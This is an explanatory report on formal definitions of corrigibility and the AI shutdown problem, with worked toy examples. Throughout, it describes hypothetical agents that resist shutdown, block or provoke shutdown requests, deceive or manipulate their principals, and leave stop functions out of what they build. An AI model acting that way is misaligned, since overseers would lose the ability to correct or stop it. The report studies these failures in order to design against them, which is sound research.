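# Formal definitions of corrigibility in sequential decision problems, and shutdown in the middle of a task

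## What the shutdown problem asks for

In AI safety, an agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people in charge of it, and does not resist, provoke or evade either. Those people, whether one owner or a company, are the agent's principal. The shutdown problem is the smallest version of this requirement. It asks for an agent that has an off button, lets its principal use the button, and is still useful.

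It is easy to write a simple program that stops when someone presses a shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which set the terms for most later work, argues that the problem arises with agents capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, physically keeping people away from the button, talking them out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button.

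### Why a task gives an agent a reason to stay on

The owner of a household robot asks it for a cup of coffee. A utility function gives every outcome a number, such as 10 for a hot cup, 8 for a lukewarm one and 0 for no coffee. This is a task utility because the numbers measure only how well the robot does its assigned task. The robot rarely knows how a course of action will turn out, so it calculates the expected utility by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. The robot moves in timesteps, and in each one it observes something and then acts. For example, it sees that the kitchen door is shut and opens it. A policy is a rule that fixes the robot's action for every situation it can observe, such as opening the door if it is shut and going round by the garden if it won't open. An agent maximises expected utility if it follows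 whichever policy has the highest expected utility.

Now the robot has an off button. The owner is reading in the living room, and if the robot walks past, there is a 30 per cent chance that he presses it. The living room route delivers a hot cup, worth 10, with probability 0.7, so its expected utility is 7. The garden route is longer and the coffee arrives lukewarm, but nobody is there to press the button, so its utility is 8 for certain. The robot goes through the garden. It accepts worse coffee to avoid the button, although its utility function has no term for the button, the owner or its own survival. If the chance of a press were 10 per cent, the living room route would have an expected utility of 9 and the robot would take it. The robot has an incentive to avoid the button whenever there is coffee to fetch, but whether that incentive changes its route depends on the probabilities and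 utilities.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that this is not specific to buttons. It compares the agent to a gambler who cares only about his average winnings. If he gets $100 for rolling a six and $10 otherwise, he expects $25. If he can flip a coin for the same prizes instead, he expects $55, and he would still choose the coin if the casino cut the $10 prize to $9. Anyone who maximises an expected value will accept some loss to make the better outcome more likely, and for an agent with an unfinished task, the better outcome is usually the one where it keeps running.

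The argument that an agent will resist shutdown predates this use of the word "corrigible". Omohundro (2008) opened with a chess-playing robot that will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the reasoning to the point that an agent that wants to play good chess, and plays none while it is off, should try to stay on. Stuart Russell's version, quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Omohundro sets aside "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, on the ground that few real systems have them. Even that goal may not be safe in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a learning agent whose designers want it to shut down, but which has come to treat steps toward shutdown as rewarding in themselves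 and may therefore stay on to keep taking them.

Soares and colleagues claim that the incentive exists for "almost any" utility function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made a claim of this kind precise. They use Markov decision processes, which consist of finite sets of states and actions and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as any policy can. In their running example, the agent can make one of three moves. One leads to a small group of states, another to a group with slightly more options, and the third to a state that the agent can never leave, which represents shutdown.

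The proof works by rearranging rewards. For example, suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up and can settle in any of five states, one of which is "off". If five different rewards are assigned to these states at random, "off" gets the highest in one arrangement out of five, so the best policy is to stay on for four out of five reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this, in which an option that leads to more possible futures is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as one that leads to fewer. They prove this for optimal policies and leave the policies that real training produces to future work.

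The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorem tells us less about any particular agent than its title suggests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help with most of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it never returns. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour it. Either most agents really would enter, in which case designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states amount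 to much the same thing, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The second answer seems right, and it makes the theorem much weaker as a forecast.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow tested the idea differently, by asking what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found some biases, including one toward choices that leave more choices for later, but he put the odds that the agent would choose to promote its own survival at no better than even.

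These objections apply to predictions about agents whose goals are unknown, and much less to the coffee robot. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses Gallow's result, gives the simplest reply. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some period, then shutting it down before that period ends necessarily reduces how far it attains the goal. This argument doesn't depend on counting reward functions. Thorstad's bank example still leaves open the possibility that an agent may care about things besides its task, and that these may outweigh its reason to stay on. The design problem is then to decide what the agent's utility function should contain, besides the task, so that the agent lets the principal press the button.

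### Five requirements for a button

Soares and colleagues start from a broad idea of corrigibility, in which an agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Formalizing all of this at once is hard, so they study the shutdown button as a simpler case. They do not expect anyone to install their button on a real machine.

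In the miniature, the programmers have two utility functions. One scores the task. It is a first attempt at writing down what they want, it may contain mistakes, and so nobody should trust it completely. The other rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single function that does the following:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
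3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent maximise the task utility.

A robot can fail by ignoring or blocking a press of its shutdown button, or, less obviously, by causing one. Suppose it scores higher for being shut down than it ever could for fetching coffee, but cannot reach the button itself. Then it has a reason to make its owner press the button, for example by setting fire to the curtains. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded too highly for shutdown may deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

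The fourth requirement matters because an agent can shut down when told to and still leave its work running elsewhere. If the robot has programmed a second machine to make the coffee, a button press that stops only the robot achieves little. This requirement is also the least clear about how much it demands, so someone has to decide how much time and effort the agent should spend on keeping its creations obedient. Without a limit, the agent might devote excessive resources to repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. The fifth requirement is needed to rule out things that do nothing, such as a brick, which would otherwise meet the definition.

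Later authors have shortened the list of requirements. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad's second paper of 2026, starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the problem in nearly the same three parts. Neither version includes the requirement about successors. Thorstad then makes three changes. He ties the requirements to specified circumstances, because the right response to shutdown may differ between situations. He replaces the button with a shutdown request, which may be a press, a spoken command or any other signal from the principal to stop. This is more useful when the agent works among people. He also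 removes the ban on causing requests, because an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. That is a fair point about an agent that raises the alarm, but it doesn't address the case of the burning curtains, and a definition that drops the ban needs another way to distinguish the two cases.

### No incentive, instead of an incentive under guard

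All but the last of the 2015 requirements concern the incentives that the utility function gives the agent. A list of forbidden acts would have been easier to write, and the obvious way to enforce one is to penalize the agent for deceiving the programmers, blocking access to the button, building agents without buttons, and so on.

Soares and colleagues reject this because the penalty leaves the agent's original reason for staying on in place. If the agent would still score higher by staying on, it now has a reason to look for a way to do so that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. A coffee robot penalized for hiding from its owner may wait until he falls asleep. With a stronger agent, the programmers have to anticipate every such gap, and the agent may be better at finding them than they are. Soares and colleagues also argue that building a machine that searches for a loophole is already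 a mistake, even if the search is certain to fail. They want to avoid a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and they compare building one to correcting a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil.

This is a judgement about good design, offered without proof. Someone who has to ship a product may prefer an imperfect penalty to none, and the argument is strongest for agents much more capable than their makers. The judgement still matters for how to define corrigibility, because a test that looks only at whether the agent resists would pass an agent held back only by safeguards, and that agent would fail the test once it found a gap in them. This is one reason to define corrigibility by the agent's preferences, even though a formal test of obedience has to start from what the agent does.

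### Act, observe the button, act

Soares and colleagues study this problem in a model with three steps. First, the agent takes one action. Next, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did. The agent then takes one last action, and the combined utility function scores the whole sequence.

The agent assigns a probability to a press after each possible first action, so it can tell that hiding the button makes a press less likely. It also reasons backward, working out which last action would score best after a press and which would score best after no press, and it chooses its first action based on both. The coffee robot first chooses between the living room and the garden, and then chooses whether to shut down or pour.

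The model needs at least three moments to represent every basic failure, because the agent can block or cause a button press only by acting before the observation, and can ignore one only by acting after it. The model is also small enough for exact proofs, and the 2015 paper uses it to show that the simple ways of combining the two utility functions fail.

This small model leaves out sequences of commands. The programmers install the task utility before the first moment, so nobody in the model ever tells the agent to do anything, and the agent has taken only one action when the observation comes. Soares and colleagues treat the extra terms that longer sequences would need as a technicality and omit them, but they recognize that real tasks make shutdown harder to specify. Suppose the signal arrives when an agent has begun to put up a building. If the agent lets go of the heavy machinery at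 once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days, and it is no longer obvious what would count as having obeyed.

The order of events matters as much as their number. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Thorstad's point is that a result about an agent's preferences before any request need not describe its preferences after one, and in his amended version of the button model the human can speak before the agent has a chance to act on the button. An agent in the middle of a task may already have had that chance, because it has been acting since the principal assigned the task. Until someone tells it to stop, it has only the preference for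 finishing, so it might obey every order it hears and still learn to avoid hearing them.

Even in the original coffee robot example, the owner asks for coffee first and might reach for the off button only afterwards. Which definitions of corrigibility still work when the shutdown request comes during a task?

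## Writing the requirement down for every timestep

Corrigibility can be defined by how an agent behaves when a shutdown request may come, without specifying the utility function that produces this behavior. Designers can then check any proposed utility function against the definition. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives such a definition for a single request and sketches how to apply it at every timestep of a longer task.

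### One request as a chain of causes

Carey and Everitt use a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of variables and arrows in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. Their shutdown problem has five variables in a chain:

1. The first decision, D1, is whatever the agent does before the principal either asks for shutdown or doesn't.
2. The request, H, is 0 if the principal asks the agent to shut down and 1 otherwise.
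3. The second decision, D2, is what the agent does next, such as stopping or carrying on.
4. Shutdown, S, is 0 if the agent and any subagents have in fact shut down.
5. The principal's utility, U, measures how well things turn out for the principal.

D2 and S are separate because an agent can decide to shut down but fail to do so, as when the coffee robot stops but its second machine keeps running. U stands for what is actually good for the principal, which is different from the task utility. The agent and its designers may not know U.

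Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users benefit from the conversation, and the other half would be better off without it. U is 1 if the chatbot keeps talking to a user who benefits, −1 if it keeps talking to one who doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down. Users who aren't manipulated ask it to shut down exactly when that is better for them, but the chatbot can manipulate users into making the opposite request.

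Consider two chatbots that obey every request they receive. The one that doesn't manipulate its users has an expected U of 1/2, because half the users gain 1 and the rest end the conversation at 0. The one that manipulates its users before obeying them shuts down for the people who would benefit and keeps talking to the people who don't, so its expected U is −1/2.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

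To rule out the second chatbot, Carey and Everitt combine three conditions under the name "shutdown instructability".

The agent must be obedient, which they write as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside, whatever the principal would otherwise have said. The agent must then shut down with certainty. They also define a weaker version, in which the agent never carries on after a request that actually occurs. An agent could meet this version just by making sure nobody ever asks it to shut down.

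The agent must also ensure that the principal is vigilant. A vigilant principal asks for shutdown whenever, given what the principal can observe, continuing has a lower expected U than shutting down, and may ask more often than that. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's plans can still be vigilant by asking every time, and better information allows the principal to ask less often. The manipulative chatbot fails this requirement because its users let it continue when they should have stopped it.

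Finally, the agent must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the principal with an expected U of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level that the modeller chooses. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a robot could remove the prop under the kitchen ceiling and hold the ceiling up itself. Its owner, rightly, won't ask it to shut down, because the ceiling would fall. In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), Ryan Carey gave the example of an AI juggling dynamite.

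Together, the three conditions guarantee that the agent's expected U is at least 0. The proof has two cases, depending on what the principal observes. In the first, carrying on is worse than shutting down, so a vigilant principal asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In the second, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well on average as if it always shut down, and by caution, always shutting down gives an expected U of at least 0.

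This guarantee is modest, because an agent that shuts down immediately and harmlessly satisfies all three conditions. Designers who want useful work must require it separately. The conditions also allow manipulation about things other than shutdown. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the principal into giving it more computing power. A vigilant principal might have no reason to stop it, because the cure outweighs the harm.

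An agent might also produce good results without following instructions. Suppose a third chatbot manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, and its expected U is 1/2, the same as for the honest chatbot. But if the users came to care only about being obeyed, its expected U would fall to −1, while shutting down would still give 0. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in the principal's values and behaviour that keeps the principal vigilant. This result is a good reason to insist on obedience even when the agent seems to know what the principal wants.

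The definition is harder to use to build an agent, because vigilance and caution both depend on U. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write U down could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for a shutdown request. They suggest partial substitutes, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) still lists as an open problem how to give an AI system a reason to provide all the information its overseer needs.

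### A job with three periods

The following example was invented for this report. An owner asks his robot to clear out the garage. The job takes three periods, and each period of work adds 10 units to the robot's task utility. After the first period, there is a 0.5 probability that the owner asks the robot to stop. If the request gets through, the work ends.

During the first period, the robot can avoid influencing the owner's request, or it can spend 2 units to either block the request or make it certain. It could block the request by shutting the heavy garage door so that it won't hear him, or make it certain by smashing his flowerpots. In all three cases, it obeys any request that reaches it.

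| First-period choice | Task utility if the owner would not have asked | Task utility if he would have asked | Expected task utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the request alone | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Block the request | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Cause the request | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the robot maximises expected task utility, it shuts the door. If a request has probability p, not blocking it is worth 30 − 20p, so blocking is better whenever p is above 0.1. The robot has no reason to cause a request, because it would lose 2 units and two periods of work by doing so.

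### Repeating the test at each timestep

Carey and Everitt extend their definition to longer tasks in a footnote. For each timestep, one can define a separate shutdown problem in which D2 is the agent's decision at that timestep and D1 is all its earlier decisions. They regard their single shutdown request as a snapshot of a process in which the agent could shut down at any moment.

In the first of these problems, D2 is the garage robot's first-period work. No request has come yet, so the robot can shut the door without failing the test for obedience. In the second problem, that work is part of D1, H is the owner's request after the first period, and D2 is the robot's choice to stop or carry on. If we set H to "shut down", the robot doesn't hear the request from behind the door and carries on, so it is not obedient.

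The robot might instead block the request by telling the owner that everything in the garage is rubbish, when some of it is his late mother's furniture. He then has no reason to ask the robot to stop. This robot passes the test for obedience, because it would stop if he asked, but fails the test for vigilance, because he doesn't know that he would be better off stopping it. The definition therefore covers both an agent that prevents the principal from making a request and one that prevents itself from receiving it.

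Like Thorstad's version of the problem, the definition does not ban the robot from causing requests to stop. If the robot smashes the flowerpots and then stops when told to, the owner has at worst asked too often, which vigilance permits. The robot passes as long as the smashed pots don't push the owner's expected utility below 0. Anyone who wants a ban on causing requests would have to add it.

The separate problems are still connected, because Carey and Everitt use the agent's whole policy, including what it will do later, to calculate the value of letting it continue. If the owner is slightly worried after the first period, he may be right to wait if he can stop the robot after the second. If the robot would ignore or block a later request, waiting is worth less to him, and he may need to stop it now.

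The modeller must also choose the neutral level more carefully when there are many timesteps. Suppose 0 is how well off the owner would have been had the robot never started. After a period of good work he may be 10 units better off. The robot could then put itself in a position where shutting it down would leave him 9 units worse off, and still count as cautious because he would remain above 0. If the modeller resets the neutral level at every timestep, the robot can't use past work to offset a new danger, but it may fail the test for ordinary jobs that are briefly awkward to interrupt, such as carrying a wardrobe down the stairs. The footnote doesn't settle which level to use.

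Vigilance becomes more demanding as the task gets longer. Carey and Everitt require it with probability 1, which they admit is strict. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing at each timestep, and the lapses are independent, its chance of getting through 100 timesteps without one is about 37 per cent. Someone also has to be watching at every timestep, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge may be impractical.

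*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines corrigibility directly for many timesteps. In every round before shutdown, the agent must shut down if either side chooses it. It must not disable, hide or press the off switch, and any subagent it creates must follow the same rules. Under this definition, the robot fails as soon as it shuts the garage door, whether or not the owner later wants to stop it. This makes the failure easier to find, because nobody has to wait for a request or work out what the owner would have wanted.

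Nayebi also tries to cover a gradual loss of control. His model includes a meter that runs from 0 to 1, and the agent may not take any action expected to raise it more than doing nothing would. The designers decide how much each kind of action raises the meter. Taken literally, the rule forbids any work they rate as even slightly riskier than doing nothing, so the agent can be useful only if their ratings are lenient. Nayebi's definition does not guarantee a good outcome for the human. He proves that an agent can satisfy the 2015 requirements that apply to a single round and still have a negative expected utility for the human, and that one that violates them can have a positive expected utility.

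### Shutting down eventually

A much weaker definition concerns only whether the agent eventually shuts down. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) mark certain states as safe, such as those where the agent has switched itself off, and assume that the agent can never leave them. A policy is "bounded time safe" if, from any starting state, it reaches a safe state with probability 1 after a finite number of steps. The more precise version requires every policy close enough to maximising the agent's reward to reach a safe state within an expected N steps.

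The robot behind the garage door can pass this test if the limit is three periods, because it blocks the owner's request, works for all three periods and then switches itself off. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, an agent may resist shutdown for a while and may inappropriately influence the decision to shut it down. Their definition can meet Carey and Everitt's third condition if only harmless shutdowns count as safe, but it does not meet the other two.

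Gunter and colleagues accept the weaker definition because they want to know whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. They prove that if every nearly optimal policy reaches a safe state within an expected N steps, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy that meets a stricter standard of near-optimality does so within an expected N + 1 steps. The theorem requires that no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one. Without that condition, an agent may "play dead" by entering a state that is almost identical to shutdown but that it eventually leaves. They show that adding such a state can change the environment very little and still result in no nearly optimal policy ever really shutting down.

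Even where the theorem applies, an agent can meet the definition by accident. If designers add a 0.1 per cent chance of shutdown to every step of any process, the process will stop after at most 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues give a general form of this example and say that it would not be an adequate solution to AI safety. A time limit may be useful as a backstop, but it doesn't let the owner choose when the agent stops.

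### What the robot would do if requests had no effect

Testers can check all of these definitions by observing the agent's behaviour. Carey and Everitt see this as an advantage, because testers don't need access to the agent's internals or the assumption that it maximises a utility function. But a designer who finds that the robot shuts the door also needs to know what gives it a reason to do so.

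*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines corrigibility as a property of the agent's goal and treats shutdown as one kind of change to that goal. The test compares the real environment with an altered one, in which changes that the principal requests through an approved channel have no effect in certain states. The goal is corrigible if the agent has the same set of best actions in both environments, for every starting state and every choice of altered states. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking a request, since it would act the same way if requests had no effect.

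The garage robot's goal fails this test. If the owner's request had no effect, leaving it alone would be worth 30 and blocking it 28, so the robot would leave the door open. In the real environment, leaving the request alone is worth only 20 and blocking it is still worth 28, so the robot shuts the door to block it. To change this choice without lowering the value of shutting the door, the designers must raise the value of leaving the request alone by more than 8 units, without giving the robot a reason to smash the flowerpots.

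## Compensating the agent for one shutdown

The garage robot shuts the door because a request to stop would make it lose two periods of work. One remedy is to compensate the robot by crediting it with some utility whenever it shuts down on request. Soares and colleagues work out how large the compensation has to be in their three-step model, first as a fixed number and then as a formula.

### Two utility functions and one button

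In the paper's notation, the agent's first action is a1, its observation is o and its last action is a2. In the simplest version, o is Pr if the programmers have pressed the button and ¬Pr if they haven't. With U_N for the task utility and U_S for the shutdown utility, the combined function U is:

- U(a1, ¬Pr, a2) = U_N(a1, ¬Pr, a2)
- U(a1, Pr, a2) = U_S(a1, Pr, a2)

U_S equals c_high if a2 shuts the agent down and c_low if it doesn't. An agent that maximised only U_S would behave the same way for any values with c_high > c_low. In the combined function, the size of c_high matters because the agent compares c_high with the utility it could get from the task.

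### Why the payment can be too small or too large

Let v(a1) be the highest task utility the agent can reach after a1 if nobody presses the button. Suppose the default first action leaves the button alone and a press then has probability p. A blocking action lowers that probability to q, but it costs something, so v(block) is less than v(default). The expected utilities are:

- EU(default) = (1 − p) × v(default) + p × c_high
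- EU(block) = (1 − q) × v(block) + q × c_high

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the net gain from blocking:

(p − q) × (v(block) − c_high) − (1 − p) × (v(default) − v(block))

The first product is the extra chance of staying on, multiplied by how much better staying on is than shutting down. The second is what the agent loses by blocking when nobody would have pressed the button anyway. Only the first product contains c_high, and it grows without limit as c_high falls, so the agent prefers any such blocking action once c_high is low enough. This is Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper.

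Theorem 2 concerns an action that raises the probability of a press from p to r, again at some cost to the task. The net gain from causing the press is:

(r − p) × (c_high − v(default)) − (1 − r) × (v(default) − v(cause))

This grows without limit as c_high rises, so above some level the agent prefers to cause the press.

Hudson illustrates the same dilemma on a small grid. An agent walks to a target across a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables these requests. If the designers penalise the agent for refusing requests, its best plan is to detour to the button first. If they reward it for accepting them, its best plan is to loop back over the tile until the tile triggers one.

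### What the garage robot would accept

When the garage robot stops, it keeps the task utility it has earned, plus compensation c. Leaving the request alone is worth 30 half the time and 10 + c the other half, or 20 + c/2 on average. Shutting the door is worth 28 whatever c is, and smashing the flowerpots is worth 8 + c.

| Compensation c | Leave the request alone | Block it | Cause it | Robot's choice |
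|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 28 | 18 | Block |
| 20 | 30 | 28 | 28 | Leave alone |
| 30 | 35 | 28 | 38 | Cause |

Leaving the request alone beats blocking it when c is above 16, and beats causing it when c is below 24. The range is this wide only because interfering reduces the robot's utility by 2 units. Without that loss, shutting the door would be worth 30 and smashing the pots 10 + c, and leaving the request alone would be at least as good as both only at c = 20, which is exactly what the two lost periods are worth. Soares and colleagues likewise point out that, in their model, the less utility the agent loses by manipulating, the closer the compensation has to be to the utility available without a press.

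If the payment is exactly right, the agent won't give up anything to change the odds of shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares it to a gambler whose coin flip decides between a red box and a blue box, each containing $100. If the casino offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75 per cent in return for cutting the blue box to $90, he refuses, because his average winnings would fall to $97.50.

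A fixed payment requires the designers to know in advance what the rest of the job will be worth. Suppose that on entering the garage the robot finds that each remaining period is worth 20 units instead of 10. With c still at 20, leaving the request alone is worth 40 and blocking it is worth 48, so the robot shuts the door. If it instead finds nothing left to do after the first period, leaving the request alone is worth 20 and causing it is worth 28, so the robot has an incentive to cause the request, which puts the flowerpots at risk.

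### Computing the payment from what the agent expects

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposes a way to set the compensation without understanding the agent's utility function. He imagines an AI whose motives nobody can fully understand, and a person ready to detonate explosives if it turns against people. The designers choose a chance event with two outcomes and arrange for one to set off the explosives with very high probability. They then adjust the AI's utility function u so that the AI is indifferent between the two outcomes.

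For each possible history up to the event, let E1 be the set of futures in which the explosive outcome occurs and E0 the set in which it doesn't. U(E1) and U(E0) are the AI's expected utilities in the two sets. In E0 the utility function stays as it was. In E1 it becomes:

u − U(E1) + U(E0)

The correction subtracts the utility the AI expected in those futures and adds the utility it expected in the others. Both sets of futures then have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing their odds. For the garage robot, U(E1) is 10 and U(E0) is 30, so the compensation is 20, as before.

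Armstrong preferred the chance event to be something like a quantum measurement, because its probability would stay constant and the AI could never be certain of the outcome beforehand. If the AI became certain that the harmless outcome was impossible, computing U(E0) would mean dividing zero by zero. A person's decision to press a button lacks both properties, since the agent can influence it and may be able to predict it.

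Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to the button. The observation o may now include other information, and U_S may be any function that rewards shutdown, including one that depends on the first action:

- If o doesn't include a press, U = U_N(a1, o, a2).
- If o includes a press, U = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1).
- The compensation is f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The last action has no effect on f, so after a press the agent takes the action that U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down. Before a press, the expected value of U_S cancels against the second term of f, leaving E[U_N | no press; a1]. The expected utility is the same if nobody presses, so this is the overall value of a1. The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as a task maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press the button.

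For the garage robot, leaving the request alone is now worth 30 and shutting the door is worth 28. Smashing the flowerpots is also worth 28, as long as it leaves any chance that the owner doesn't ask. The robot won't give up any value to interfere, and the designers no longer have to guess what the work is worth.

But an agent that won't accept a loss in order to interfere may still interfere for other reasons. If the closed door also kept out a draught and made the work slightly easier, the robot would shut it and not hear the owner's request. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses small games of this kind. A robot has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50 for the human unless the human can shut the robot down. Carey compensates the robot with what it would have expected to receive by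 carrying on after reaching the button. If avoiding the button brings the robot a trivial loss, it doesn't avoid it, and the human can achieve an expected utility of 0.9. If avoiding the button brings a trivial gain, perhaps because the robot can use the button's hardware for something else, no strategy gives the human a positive expected utility.

Carey also considers making the robot exactly indifferent between avoiding the button and accepting it, but this often leaves its choice undefined. The designers could tell it to defer to the human whenever two options tie, but then it would have to defer every time it could affect the chance of shutdown. There would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

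### A hoist with no stop function

Soares and colleagues identify a more serious problem with their formula. Suppose the garage robot is writing software for a motorised hoist, and including a stop function for the hoist would lower task utility by 0.1. The designers set U_S at 0 if everything stops after a press and at −1,000 if the hoist keeps swinging a load over the owner's head.

With the stop function, the robot's expected utility is 29.9 if the owner doesn't press. If he does, it gets 0 from U_S and 29.9 in compensation. Without the stop function, its expected utility is 30 if he doesn't press. If he does, it gets −1,000 from U_S, but the compensation rises to 1,030, so the total is again 30. So the robot leaves the stop function out, and would still do so if the designers changed −1,000 to −1,000,000.

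Theorem 6 states the general result that the agent will take any gain in task utility, however small, no matter how much worse it then shuts down. It will also build a successor without a button, or rewrite its own code so that it no longer responds to one, if doing so gains it any task utility. This violates the fourth of the 2015 requirements, which concerns subagents and successors. The authors doubt that there is an easy fix, because an agent that acts exactly like a task maximiser until someone presses the button has to accept the extra 0.1.

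Fixed compensation does better here. If the robot receives c = 20 only when the hoist stops too, including the stop function is worth 29.9, while leaving it out is worth 20, the average of an even chance of 30 or 10. So the formula solves the problem of valuing the unfinished work but removes the robot's reason to shut down properly.

*Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, blames the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. It attributes the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, and draws from it the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." When the agent makes several choices in sequence, its designers face a dilemma. If the agent judges the future by its current compensation figure, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different one. If it anticipates the later figures, anything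 that would make a shutdown go badly also raises the compensation it expects, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use a similar correction to move an agent from one reward function to another at a set time. Their example is a robot that hands out age wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Without the correction, the robot gives wristbands to everybody, even teenagers, so that it can serve more drinks. The correction makes it give them only to people who look old enough. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction isn't stable, since the agent could delete it without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward after the switch, so that the agent keeps a small stake in that reward.

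This helps up to a point in the hoist example. If the robot keeps a thousandth of U_S, leaving out the stop function lowers its utility by 1 unit after a press, or 0.5 on average, so it will give up 0.1 to include the function. But if blocking the request lowers its utility by less than 0.1, it does better still by leaving out the stop function and blocking the request, so the stake can also give it a reason to avoid shutdown.

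### Pressing the button on bad news

The formula's other failure comes from the phrase "given no press". Soares and colleagues describe an agent that will see the result of a coin toss along with the state of its button. The task utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so if the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10, and the formula gives the agent a utility of 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

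An agent like this may take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it gets the best result. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage whenever it is disappointed, so that people press the button for it. But if its programmers would shut it down in response to what it considers excellent news, it has a reason to change how they respond. It therefore has reasons both to cause presses and to prevent them, even though the formula leaves it unwilling to give up any utility just to change the probability of a press.

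Armstrong's original formula handles the coin differently because it compares only futures with the same history. If the coin has already come up tails, the agent would get 0 without a press, so its compensation should also bring it to 0, and the agent gains nothing from the arm. But once the arm exists, the button is always pressed after tails, so the formula divides by zero. Armstrong hoped to avoid this by using a quantum measurement.

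Giving the two utility functions fixed weights doesn't solve the problem either. Arbital describes an agent that gives a weight of 75 per cent to the task utility given no press and 25 per cent to the shutdown utility given a press, whatever the real probability of a press. If an asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, the agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as though it had cut the chance of impact to 25 per cent. With a lottery ticket, it would similarly commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses.

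Soares and colleagues think this failure may be easier to repair than the one with the hoist. The agent would have to consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what it could infer from nobody having pressed it. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a rule of this kind, which cuts the link between the press and its causes. Arbital's entry suggests that an agent following this rule might misbehave in another way, by assigning a very low probability to the world it is in.

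### An agent that wants to be off

The designers could also deliberately make shutdown the better of the two cases rather than balance them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down, with the assigned task as a secondary goal in case it fails. An AI too weak to reach its off switch would work on the task, while one more capable than its makers intended would reach the switch and turn itself off, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

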